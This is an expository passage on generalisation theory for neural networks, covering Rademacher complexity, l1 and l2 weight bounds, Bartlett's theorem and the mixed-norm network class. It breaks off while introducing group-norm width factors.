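# Deep network classes defined by l1 and l2 bounds on the weights, and their role in generalisation theory

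## Background on weight size and generalisation

An artificial neural network computes a function of its input that is determined by a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function fits a set of examples. How well the function will do on new examples depends in part on how rich a set of functions training could have produced. In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of this dependence, that set can be restricted either by limiting the number of weights or by limiting their size while leaving their number free. Network classes with l1 and l2 bounds limit the size. Such a class contains every function that some network of a given depth can compute while the norms of its weights stay below a fixed level. In the best-known class, an l2 bound applies to the weights entering each first-layer unit and an l1 bound to the weights entering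 each later unit, with no limit on the number of units.

### Networks, norms and the generalisation gap

A fully connected network arranges its units in layers. Its input is a vector x of d numbers. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input by the weight on the edge between them, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the sum. The second hidden layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on through k hidden layers, until a single output unit takes a weighted sum of the last one. In matrix form,

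f(x) = Wₖ₊₁ σ(Wₖ σ(… σ(W₁x))),

where σ acts on each entry separately. There are k+1 weight matrices, and each row of a matrix holds the incoming weights of one unit. The width H is the number of units in a hidden layer. If a unit needs a constant offset, an extra input with the fixed value 1 supplies it. Older theory mostly concerns sigmoid units, whose σ is a smooth S-shaped function with bounded output. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, work mainly with the rectified linear unit or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which has no upper limit.

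The l1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so (3, −4) has l1 norm 7 and l2 norm 5. For a vector with d entries, the l1 norm is at least as large as the l2 norm and at most √d times as large. The two are equal when only one entry is nonzero, and the ratio reaches √d when all entries have the same nonzero magnitude. A per-unit bound limits the norm of each unit's incoming weights separately, while an overall bound limits the norm of all the network's weights together. Weight decay, the common practice of penalising the sum of squared weights during training, keeps the overall l2 norm down.

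Training uses a sample of n independent pairs (x, y) from an unknown distribution, and a loss function that measures how badly f(x) predicts y. The generalisation gap is the expected loss on a new pair minus the average loss on the sample. For a function chosen before anyone saw the data, the gap typically shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, because the sample loss is an average of n independent terms. But training uses the sample to choose its function, and may well choose one whose loss on the sample is lower than its expected loss. The usual solution is to bound the gap for all functions in the class at once, so that the bound covers whichever one training picks. The size of this bound depends on how rich the class is.

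### Why counting weights stops helping

The classical measure of a function class's richness is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label plus and minus in every possible way. With high probability, every function in the class has a misclassification rate of at most its error on the n training examples plus c√(V/n), for some constant c. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) gives this improved form of a classical result. For networks of hard-threshold units, Neyshabur and colleagues note that V equals the number of edges up to logarithmic factors. Accordingly, the sample sizes derived for such networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988) grow at least as fast as the number of weights.

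A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units has 785,000 weights. With 60,000 training examples, √(785,000/60,000) is about 3.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even with c = 1 and no logarithms.

When the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, zero training error alone cannot guarantee low expected error for every distribution. Suppose the class can label some set of 2n points in every way, and the distribution is uniform over those points. A sample of n examples includes at most half of them, so the class contains a function that is right on every training example and wrong on every other point. Its expected error is at least one half. Yet Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …*, pointed out that networks often do well with far fewer training examples than weights. Something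 other than the number of weights must therefore be limiting these networks.

The number of weights in a network can be a misleading measure of the range of functions it can compute. If σ is the identity, a network of any width and depth computes a linear combination of its d inputs, so extra units add weights but no new functions. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *The Dimensions of Neural Networks*, offer this as the intuition behind bounds that depend on the size of the parameters and not on their number. A sigmoid is nearly linear close to zero, so a sigmoid network with small weights behaves somewhat like a linear one.

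### Rademacher complexity

A measure of richness that responds to the size of the weights has to look at the values of the functions as well as their signs. Rademacher complexity does this by testing how well the class can match pure noise. Fix the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and attach to each a random sign εᵢ, plus or minus with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F is

R(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n)(ε₁f(x₁) + … + εₙf(xₙ)) ],

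where E averages over the signs and "sup" is the largest value that functions in F reach or approach. Averaging over the inputs too gives the plain Rademacher complexity. Bartlett and Mendelson originally put 2/n in place of 1/n and took absolute values, and for that reason constants differ from paper to paper.

Three points are enough to show how Rademacher complexity behaves. A class with a single function scores 0, because the signs average out. A class with two functions, the constants +1 and −1, scores 1/2. Two of the eight sign patterns have all signs equal, so one of the constants matches them perfectly and scores 1. In the other six, the signs split two against one, and the better constant scores 1/3. The average is (2·1 + 6·⅓)/8 = 1/2. If the points lie on a line and the class also includes the two step functions that switch from −1 to +1 between neighbouring points, four patterns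 have a perfect match and the other four still score 1/3, so the complexity rises to 2/3. A class that can produce all eight patterns scores 1. It can fit any labels on the three points, so its training error on them gives no information about how well it generalises.

Weight size matters once the functions take real values. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the functions w·x, where w has l2 norm at most B, the quantity to maximise is (ε₁w₁ + ε₂w₂)/2, with each ε equal to ±1. Its maximum is B/√2, about 0.71B, for any choice of signs, and is reached when w points in the direction (ε₁, ε₂). If B bounds the l1 norm instead, the maximum is B/2, reached by putting all the weight on one coordinate. Doubling B doubles both maxima, even though there are still only two weights.

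The standard theorem converts complexity into a guarantee. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and c and is L-Lipschitz in the prediction, meaning that a change of t in f(x) changes the loss by at most L·t. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in F satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + 2L·R(F) + c√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

with R(F) in its plain, averaged form. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2008), in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, state it this way and credit Bartlett and Mendelson.

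Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most c/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a general result about functions of many independent variables, the largest gap stays close to its average. The last term of the bound accounts for the deviation from that average. The proof bounds the average itself by replacing the expected loss with the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n examples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so each difference of losses can be multiplied by a random sign. Splitting the differences then gives a bound of twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. By the contraction principle, this complexity is at most L times that of the predictions.

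With c = 1, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.006, so R(F) almost entirely determines how tight the bound is. The 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, is discontinuous and so has no Lipschitz constant. Margin bounds handle this by also penalising the network for training examples that it classifies correctly by only a small margin.

This reduction loses little. If a class contains −f along with every f, and its values lie between −1 and 1, then the expected largest deviation between true and sample averages is at least half of R(F) − 1/√n. This inequality is due to van der Vaart and Wellner and is quoted in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020). A class with high complexity therefore contains functions with a large gap, though the theorem does not establish whether training ends up at one of them.

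### Linear predictors under l2 and l1 bounds

The theory is nearly complete for linear predictors w·x, which are networks with no hidden layer. VC dimension gives a generalisation bound of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Wang calls this bound unsuitable for high-dimensional models in *Norm-constrained Hypothesis Class*, a chapter of university course notes. Norm bounds suit these models better, and their proofs take a few lines.

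Let w have l2 norm at most B and every input l2 norm at most X. For fixed signs, the best w points along the vector Σεᵢxᵢ, so

R(F) = (B/n) · E‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖₂ ≤ (B/n) · √(E‖Σεᵢxᵢ‖₂²) = (B/n) · √(Σ‖xᵢ‖₂²) ≤ BX/√n.

The first inequality is Jensen's, since an average is at most the root of the average square. In the next step, multiplying out the square gives terms εᵢεⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ, which average to zero when i ≠ j. The dimension d does not appear in the resulting bound, (B/n)√(Σ‖xᵢ‖₂²). Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, take this independence of dimension as the model for what a theory of deep networks should achieve. The bound can be improved by at most a factor of √2, since the lower bound of Awasthi and colleagues matches it up to that factor.

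For the l1 case, let w have l1 norm at most B and let every coordinate of every input lie between −X and X. The best w now puts all its weight on the coordinate j for which |Σᵢεᵢxᵢⱼ| is largest. The complexity is therefore B/n times the expected maximum of 2d random sums, one for each coordinate and each sign. Massart's lemma bounds such a maximum. Say there are N sums, each of the form Σεᵢaᵢ with ‖a‖₂ ≤ r, and write M for the expected maximum. For any λ > 0,

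exp(λM) ≤ the sum over all N of E exp(λΣεᵢaᵢ) ≤ N·exp(λ²r²/2).

Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2, and the best λ turns the right-hand side into r√(2 ln N). Here N = 2d and r ≤ X√n, so

R(F) ≤ BX√(2 ln(2d)/n).

Kakade and colleagues obtain the same bound by a different argument, based on convex duality. This bound does depend on the dimension d, but only through the square root of its logarithm. Awasthi and colleagues show that this dependence cannot be removed altogether. If n examples have d = 2ⁿ coordinates that run through all possible sign patterns, then one coordinate exactly matches whatever signs are drawn, and the complexity is B however large n is. They concede that so many coordinates per example would be unrealistic in most applications.

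Take images with 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, the format of many small digit pictures. The l2 norm of an input can reach √784 = 28, while no coordinate exceeds 1 and √(2 ln 1568) is about 3.8. The l2 bound is then 28B/√n and the l1 bound 3.8B/√n. It would be a mistake to conclude that l1 is seven times better, because the two B's measure different things. A fair comparison holds the weight vector fixed. Suppose its l2 norm is 1 and it spreads its weight evenly over s pixels, so that its l1 norm is √s:

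| Pixels with non-zero weight | l2 bound, times √n | l1 bound, times √n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 28 | 12.1 |
| 53 | 28 | 27.9 |
| 784 | 28 | 107 |

The l1 bound is smaller when the predictor relies on 53 pixels or fewer, and the l2 bound is smaller when it relies on more. In general, the two bounds for inputs of this kind cross at d/(2 ln 2d) pixels. This number is lower when the images are mostly dark. If no image has more than 100 lit pixels, the l2 norm of each input is at most 10, and the l2 bound is smaller from seven pixels on.

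Adding irrelevant measurements between 0 and 1 until d = 10,000, all with weight zero, can raise the l2 input norm to 100, while the l1 factor rises only from 3.8 to 4.5. This is the standard case for l1, with many candidate inputs of which few matter. Splitting each pixel into four identical copies that share its old weight equally has a different effect. The input norm doubles, but the l2 norm of the weights halves, so the l2 bound stays the same. The l2 bound can therefore accurately be called "free of dimension" as long as one accounts for the input norm. With B = 1, the l2 bound for the original images is 28/√n, which equals √(d/n), the same rate that the VC dimension gives. The gain over counting parameters comes from inputs or weights whose norms are smaller than the dimension would allow.

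For weights with a bounded lp norm, where p is between 1 and 2, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound whose constant does not depend on the dimension, though it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Limiting the size of each weight to B gives only the weak bound 784B/√n for the pixel images, so capping the largest weight is a poor way to control a unit with many inputs.

### Bartlett's theorem for deep sigmoid networks

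Bartlett carried this kind of guarantee over to networks with hidden layers. The 1996 paper sketches the proofs, and the journal version is Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*. The networks have l layers of sigmoid units, counting the output unit, so l = k+1. The coordinates of the input are bounded, and the incoming weights of every unit have l1 norm at most B. Nothing limits the number of units. With high probability, every such network has a misclassification rate of at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order

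(cB)^(l(l+1)/2) · √((ln d)/n),

where c is a constant and further logarithmic factors are left out. The error estimate is the fraction of training examples on which the output has the wrong sign or a magnitude below some fixed γ. Small squared error keeps this fraction small: if the labels are ±1 and the average squared error is e, the fraction is at most e/(1−γ)², so an average of 0.04 with γ = 0.5 leaves at most 16% of the examples.

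The width drops out because of an approximation lemma that goes back to Maurey. Suppose a unit's incoming weights have l1 norm B and the outputs of the layer below lie between −1 and 1. To estimate the unit's weighted sum, we pick N of those outputs at random, each with probability proportional to the absolute value of its weight. We then multiply each by the sign of its weight, average them, and multiply by B. The estimate is correct on average, and its mean squared error is at most B²/N. About B²/γ² of the lower units are therefore enough for accuracy γ, regardless of the layer's width.

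The exponent comes from applying the argument layer by layer. Bartlett uses the fat-shattering dimension, a relative of the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points on which the functions can produce every pattern of above and below a reference level, with a margin of at least γ. Going up one layer multiplies this dimension by about B²/γ². The lower layers must also be accurate to about γ/B, because a weighted sum of l1 norm B can magnify errors in its inputs B times. The top layer therefore contributes a factor of B², the next one B⁴, and the bottom one B²ˡ. Their product is B to the power l(l+1), and the square root in the error bound halves the exponent. The result is 3 for two layers, which matches the B³ in the 1998 abstract, 6 for three layers and 55 for ten.

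The bound grows rapidly with B and with depth. With d = 784 and n = 60,000, √((ln d)/n) is about 0.01. If c and the omitted logarithms are set to 1, which understates the bound, the added term for a two-layer network is about 0.67 with B = 4, and the bound is vacuous with B = 5. For ten layers with B = 2, the 0.01 is multiplied by 2⁵⁵. The theorem was therefore of little use as a numerical guarantee for networks of any depth.

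Bartlett's result changed the quantity that people thought they had to control. A two-layer sigmoid network with unlimited hidden units has infinite VC dimension, so under the older theory no number of examples is enough to guarantee generalisation. If the weights are bounded, its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every γ above zero, and a finite sample is enough. Bartlett also argued that the result supports weight decay and early stopping (halting training before the fit is complete), which keep weights small and had until then been heuristics. Bartlett said the explanation applies if the networks that succeed in practice have both small weights and small training error. Whether they do is a question about trained networks that no theorem of this kind can settle.

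Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000) soon tightened the bounds for l1-bounded weights using the theory of Gaussian and empirical processes. For two-layer networks, a theorem of Bartlett and Mendelson implies a complexity of order B²√((ln d)/n), reducing Bartlett's factor of B³ to B².

The first layer was still a problem because a unit with many inputs can have a large l1 norm even when each weight is small. A unit that reads 784 pixels with weights of 0.05 each has an incoming l1 norm of 39, which is far too large for these bounds to be useful, although its l2 norm is only 1.4. Bartlett also proved a version that does not restrict the first layer's weights, but it replaces the factor ln d with d. An l2 bound on that layer avoids both problems when the inputs have moderate l2 norm.

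## The class with l2 bounds on the first layer and l1 bounds above it

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, put an l2 bound on the first layer and keep an l1 bound on every layer above it. They introduced the class to analyse a kernel-based learning algorithm, but its definition does not depend on the algorithm.

### Definition

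Assumption A in their paper, with B in place of their L, sets three conditions:

- every input x has l2 norm at most 1;
- every unit i in the first hidden layer satisfies Σⱼ (W₁)ᵢⱼ² ≤ B²;
- every unit i in a later layer p, including the output unit, satisfies Σⱼ |(Wₚ)ᵢⱼ| ≤ B.

The mixed-norm class contains every function that a network with k hidden layers can compute under these conditions. In the paper, the index i in the first-layer condition runs from 1 to d, the number of inputs, but this is a misprint and i should run over all first-layer units. The proofs need the bound for every unit, and the printed condition allows weights of any size in units after the d-th. The conference version, Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2016), has the same misprint.

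Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization*, build the class up one layer at a time. Write F₀ for the linear functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖₂ ≤ B. For k ≥ 1, Fₖ contains all functions

w₁σ(f₁(x)) + … + w_Hσ(f_H(x)), with f₁, …, f_H in Fₖ₋₁ and |w₁| + … + |w_H| ≤ B,

where H can be any finite number. (They allow other norms in F₀ and assume an activation with values between −1 and 1, but the recursion works equally well for the ReLU.)

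The two definitions give the same functions. In a layered network, the weighted sum that enters a unit is the output of a network with fewer layers, so the recursive definition includes every layered network. Conversely, the functions f₁, …, f_H in the recursion may each come from a separate network. Placing these networks side by side, with zero weights between them, gives one layered network. The zeros do not change the norm of any unit's incoming weights.

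Copying a unit therefore does not increase the norm under a per-unit bound. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that every function in such a class can be represented, with the same norm, by a network in which each hidden unit feeds only one unit above it. They regard this as a weakness, since much of the appeal of deep networks is that they can reuse low-level features for several purposes, and reuse does not lower the norm under a per-unit bound.

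### The class as a scaled convex hull

The symmetric convex hull of a set G of functions is the set of all finite sums w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … with each gⱼ in G and |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ 1. It consists of the weighted averages of functions in G and their negatives. The recursion can then be written in one line:

Fₖ = B · (symmetric convex hull of σ(Fₖ₋₁)),

where σ(Fₖ₋₁) is the set of functions σ(f) with f in Fₖ₋₁. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, base a general theory of deep networks on this recursion. They also include the limits that ever wider networks approach.

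The class is therefore convex. If f and g belong to it, so does (f + g)/2, because placing the two networks side by side and halving their output weights gives an output unit with l1 norm at most B/2 + B/2 = B. The combined network can have twice as many units, so a limit on the width would generally destroy convexity. Although the set of functions is convex, the training loss remains non-convex as a function of the weights.

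The hull is also the reason the width needs no limit. Rademacher complexity depends on how large Σᵢ εᵢf(xᵢ) can become for random signs εᵢ. If f = Σⱼ wⱼσ(fⱼ), this sum equals Σⱼ wⱼSⱼ, where Sⱼ = Σᵢ εᵢσ(fⱼ(xᵢ)) measures how well the j-th hidden unit matches the signs. The sum is at most B times the largest |Sⱼ|, and a network reaches this value by putting its whole output weight, B or −B, on the best unit. Adding units to the last hidden layer therefore helps only if one of them matches the signs better than the current best unit does. For lower layers, the argument also needs the contraction principle, because an activation lies between each layer and the next.

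Fitting real labels can take many units, but a finite number is always enough. Nakhleh and Nowak study minimising the loss on n examples plus a penalty on the norm that their hulls define. For the ReLU, they prove that some optimal solution is an ordinary network with at most n units in the last hidden layer, n² in the one below, and so on. With 100 examples and two hidden layers, 10,000 units in the first and 100 in the second are enough. Whether these numbers can be reduced is open.

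### Why the norms differ between layers

Bounding a weighted sum requires a norm for the weights and a matching norm for the values they multiply. In the first layer, both are l2 norms, and Cauchy-Schwarz gives |w·x| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂. If ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₂ ≤ B, the sum entering a first-layer unit lies between −B and B, regardless of the number of inputs.

Higher up, the available information is different. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer has an output of at most B, but there can be any number of them, so the l2 norm of all the outputs together can be as large as B√H. The useful inequality is now

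|w·h| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · maxⱼ|hⱼ|,

which limits the sum entering a second-layer unit to B². Each further layer contributes another factor of B, so the network's output lies between −Bᵏ⁺¹ and Bᵏ⁺¹. An l2 bound on the output unit would not achieve this. If H hidden units all have output 1 and the output weights are all B/√H, the l2 norm of these weights is B but the output is B√H, which grows with the width.

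In *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks*, Jiao, Wang and Yang (2022) express the same fact in terms of matrices. The largest l1 norm of any row of W is the largest factor by which W can magnify the maximum absolute entry of a vector. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so with 1-Lipschitz activations such as the ReLU, moving x by a distance t changes the output by at most Bᵏ⁺¹t.

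### An l1 bound on the first layer as well

Zhang and colleagues also consider Bartlett's arrangement, in which all layers have l1 bounds and every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. To make such a network satisfy Assumption A, they divide the inputs by √d and multiply the first-layer weights by √d. The function stays the same and the inputs have l2 norm at most 1, but the l2 norm of a first-layer unit's weights can rise to √d·B, which is 28B for images with 784 pixels.

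If a unit reads only one coordinate, its l1 and l2 norms are equal, so the conversion increases its norm by the full factor of √d. A unit with l1 norm B that spreads its weight evenly over all d inputs has l2 norm B/√d, which the conversion increases only to B. In the opposite direction, the effects are reversed. Inputs of l2 norm at most 1 already have coordinates between −1 and 1, so they need no rescaling. An evenly spread unit with l2 norm B has l1 norm √d·B, while a unit that reads one coordinate keeps its norm.

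As with linear predictors, the better choice depends on how long the inputs are and how many of their coordinates each unit uses. Golowich and colleagues' guarantee for an l1 first layer likewise contains the logarithm of d.

Dividing all inputs by the same constant to satisfy ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1 only changes the units, because the first-layer weights can absorb the constant. In their experiments on digit images, Zhang and colleagues instead scale each image separately to l2 norm 1, which removes differences in overall contrast between images.

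### An example network and its rescalings

Take a ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. Its first-layer rows are (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, −2), and its output weights are (0.5, −1, 0.5), so

f(x) = 0.5σ(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − σ(x₁) + 0.5σ(−2x₂).

The rows have l2 norms 1, 1 and 2, and the output weights have l1 norm 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, so B = 2 is the smallest bound these weights satisfy. At x = (0.6, −0.8), the hidden outputs are 0, 0.6 and 1.6, so f(x) = −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2.

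By the sensitivity bound, moving the input by t changes f by at most 2·2·t = 4t. The true maximum is lower, because f is steepest where the second and third units are active and the first is not, and there f(x) = −x₁ − x₂, which has slope √2 ≈ 1.4. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) calls a product of layer norms like this one the network's Lipschitz constant, but in general the product is only an upper bound on that constant.

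Suppose we now halve the third row to (0, −1) and double its output weight to 1. The third term becomes σ(−x₂), which equals 0.5σ(−2x₂) for every input, so the function is unchanged. But the l1 norm of the output weights is now 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, so the network no longer satisfies the bound B = 2.

This is possible because the ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore does not change the function. Class membership is a property of the function, so f belongs to the class with B = 2 because at least one set of its weights fits, even though others do not. If we scale all three rows to l2 norm √2.5, the output weights also have l1 norm √2.5, so f even fits B ≈ 1.58, the smallest bound achievable by rescaling these three units. Rescaling does not change the path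 norm, so the path norm avoids this ambiguity.

Because the ReLU is homogeneous, one layer's weights can also be scaled down and another's scaled up without changing the function. Jiao and colleagues prove that any ReLU network can be rescaled so that each hidden layer has norm at most 1 and the output layer absorbs the remaining factor. If the layers have separate bounds B₁, …, Bₖ₊₁, the set of functions depends only on their product. For example, a two-layer ReLU network with a bound of 2 on both layers gives the same class as one with a bound of 1 on the first layer and 4 on the output. The conversion from l1 to l2 inputs should therefore multiply this product by √d only once. Raising the bound to √d·B in every layer would multiply it by √d once per layer, which is a factor of 784 instead of 28 for a two-layer network on the pixel images.

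Rescaling also connects the mixed norms with weight decay. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming l2 norm a and output weight v. It contributes a² + v² to the sum of squared weights, which is at least 2a|v|, with equality when the unit is rescaled so that a = |v|. The smallest sum of squares that rescaling can reach is therefore twice the sum of the products a|v|. If the units are instead rescaled so that every first-layer row has l2 norm 1, the sum of the products is the l1 norm of the output weights. In the example, rescaling reduces the sum of squares from 7.5 to 5, twice the 2.5 found above. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that weight decay, a standard training method, is equivalent on a two-layer ReLU network to bounding the l2 norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights and penalising the l1 norm of the output weights.

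Other activations do not permit these exchanges. If the example uses the S-shaped function tanh, the third term at (0.6, −0.8) changes from 0.5·tanh(1.6) ≈ 0.46 to tanh(0.8) ≈ 0.66. Larger incoming weights make a tanh unit's step steeper, and a unit with small incoming weights cannot match that shape, whatever its output weight. Nakhleh and Nowak point out that l1 limits on the hidden layers exclude no ReLU network as long as the output weights are free, but do exclude many networks with other activations. To avoid this, they build the hull from the functions σ(st)/s for every scale s > 0, which allows steep units but counts them toward the bound in proportion to s.

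### Limits that resemble the per-unit l1 bound

The l1 bound applies to the sum of absolute values along a row of the weight matrix. This is easy to confuse with a limit on single entries, on columns (the outgoing weights of a unit) or on a whole layer. Four weight matrices between layers of 1,000 units show the differences:

| Non-zero entries | Largest entry | Largest row sum | Largest column sum | Sum over the layer |
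|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries, each 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| First column, each 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First row, each 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| A single entry of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With B = 1, only the third matrix violates the bound, because it adds up 1,000 outputs in a single unit. A limit of 1 on every entry would allow it, as would a limit of 1 on every column. Jiao and colleagues likewise note that, in approximation results that cap the largest weight, the cap does not directly control generalisation. A limit of 1 on the whole layer's sum would exclude all three matrices, even though the first two cannot increase the largest output of the layer below.

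The notation is easy to misread because Golowich and colleagues define ‖W‖ₚ,q from the columns of W in their preliminaries, but later use ‖W‖₁,∞ for the largest l1 norm of a row. Their theorem concerns rows, which contain the incoming weights of each unit.

### Biases and activations that are not zero at zero

Assumption A has no biases. An extra input with the value 1 provides them for the first layer, but increases the input's l2 norm. If ‖x‖₂ ≤ 1, the vector (x, 1) can have l2 norm √2, so we must divide it by √2 and multiply the first-layer weights by √2. Zhang and colleagues do the same for inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. These inputs have l2 norm √d, so the factor is √(d+1).

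A bias in a later layer needs a constant output from the layer below, and one extra unit per layer can pass this constant upwards. For the ReLU, σ(1) = 1, so the extra unit needs only one incoming weight, equal to 1, from its predecessor. Jiao and colleagues use this construction to show that a network with biases is equivalent to a network one unit wider with biases only at the input. Each bias counts towards its unit's l1 norm like any other weight, and passing the constant through the upper layers does not require a larger B if B ≥ 1. For other activations, Maiale and colleagues replace the weight of 1 with 1/σ(1). For tanh this is about 1.31, so B must be at least that large.

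Some activations create constants of their own. The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) equals 1/2 at z = 0, so a unit whose incoming weights are all zero still has output 1/2. To separate this effect, write σ(z) = σ(0) + σ₀(z), where σ₀(0) = 0. The weighted sum then splits into

Σⱼ wⱼσ₀(fⱼ(x)) + σ(0)·Σⱼ wⱼ.

The second part is a bias, and the l1 bound limits its size to |σ(0)|·B, or B/2 for the logistic sigmoid, however many units there are. The l1 theorem of Golowich and colleagues needs this step because it assumes σ(0) = 0, though it does not assume homogeneity. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies directly to a smooth sigmoid with σ(0) = 1/2.

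### Whether the l1 bound makes networks sparse

The l1 bound does not force networks in this class to be sparse. For example, an output unit that averages 1,000 hidden units gives each a weight of 0.001, so none of the weights is zero, yet their l1 norm is 1, which satisfies the bound for any B ≥ 1. Zhang and colleagues write that l1 regularisation "imposes sparsity on the neural network", and the paper on random initialization repeats the claim, but it is false as a statement about the class.

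Both papers refer to the 2013 journal version of work by Thom and Palm (2016), in *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning*, for evidence that sparse connections can improve performance. But Thom and Palm reject the l1 norm on its own as a measure of sparseness, because it changes with the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the norm without making any connection appear or disappear. They use a measure due to Hoyer, which for a vector w with m entries is

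(√m − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√m − 1).

The measure equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0, its lowest possible value, when all entries have the same magnitude, as in the averaging unit. Thom and Palm's improvements on handwritten digits came from forcing the weights to a chosen level of this measure, so they are not evidence for an l1 bound.

Sparsity implies an l1 bound if the individual weights are also bounded. A unit with s non-zero weights of magnitude at most b has l1 norm at most sb. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their algorithm covers sufficiently sparse networks holds in this sense. Without the limit b, a unit with a single incoming weight of a million would be sparse but would violate every reasonable l1 bound.

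As the linear case showed, the best weight vector under an l1 bound can put everything on one coordinate, while an l2 bound usually leaves no weight at zero. Training with an l1 penalty therefore tends to produce sparsity by setting some weights exactly to zero, but a network can belong to the class without having any zero weights. According to Nakhleh and Nowak, limiting the largest row norm encourages each unit to have few incoming connections but, unlike some other penalties, does not encourage the removal of whole units.

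Every l1-bounded unit has a good sparse approximation, by the Maurey lemma behind Bartlett's theorem. If the 1,000 hidden units have outputs between −1 and 1, 100 of them are enough to approximate the average of all 1,000 with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. The algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper on random initialization relies on this. To reach accuracy ε, it combines only about 1/ε² subnetworks at each layer, however wide the network it is compared with.

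## Which norms make network width irrelevant

An l2 bound on the output unit's weights lets the output grow with the network's width, but an l1 bound does not. Neyshabur and colleagues determine which other norms prevent this growth, within a family that has two adjustable exponents and includes both per-unit bounds and weight decay.

### The group-norm family

For exponents p and q, the group norm of a weight matrix W takes the lp norm of each row and combines the results with an lq norm:

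‖W‖ₚ,q = (‖w₁‖ₚ^q + … + ‖w_H‖ₚ^q)^(1/q).

With q = ∞ this is the largest row norm, so limiting it bounds each unit separately. With q = p it is the overall lp norm of the entries, which is the Frobenius norm when p = q = 2. The exponent q determines how much extra units count towards the bound. At q = ∞ any number of units can be added as long as no row norm exceeds the limit, while at q = 1 each unit adds its full row norm to the total.

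There are two ways to combine the layers. The additive measure μ applies the lq norm to all units of the network at once, as weight decay does. The multiplicative measure γ is the product of the k+1 layer norms. Since an arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean,

μ ≥ (k+1)^(1/q) · γ^(1/(k+1)),

with equality when all layers have the same norm. In a ReLU network, equality is always within reach. Scale every layer to the geometric mean of the layer norms. The scaling factors multiply to 1, so the function does not change. The two measures therefore define the same classes of functions, and a bound on one translates into a bound on the other.

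In the three-unit example network above, the first layer has Frobenius norm √6 and the output layer √1.5. Their product is γ = 3, and μ = √7.5 ≈ 2.74. Scaling both layers to √3 lowers μ to √6 ≈ 2.45, the smallest value possible with γ = 3. (Rescaling the hidden units one by one lowers γ itself, to 2.5.)

Biases in the upper layers break this equivalence. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, give the example

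f(x) = 1 − σ(1 − x) − σ(−x − 1).

Dividing the weights and biases of the first layer by 100 and multiplying those of the output layer by 100 leaves the product of the norms unchanged. But if the output bias was 1, it is now 100, and the network computes f(x) + 99 instead of f(x). The factor can be arbitrarily large, so a bound on the product alone leaves the Rademacher complexity infinite, whatever the norm. Xu and Wang instead bound each layer separately, and obtain the same dependence on width as Neyshabur and colleagues.

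### The width factor

Let p* be the dual exponent of p, defined by 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The dual of 1 is ∞, and 2 is its own dual. For ReLU networks of width H with γ at most G, Neyshabur and colleagues prove

R(F) ≤ G · (2H^[1/p* − 1/q]₊)ᵏ · R_lin,

where [z]₊ is the larger of z and 0, and R_lin is the complexity of linear functions whose weights have lp norm at most 1. The proof peels off one layer at a time. The factor 2ᵏ is a cost of depth, and later proofs reduce it. The power of H has a different origin, which a single hidden layer is enough to show.

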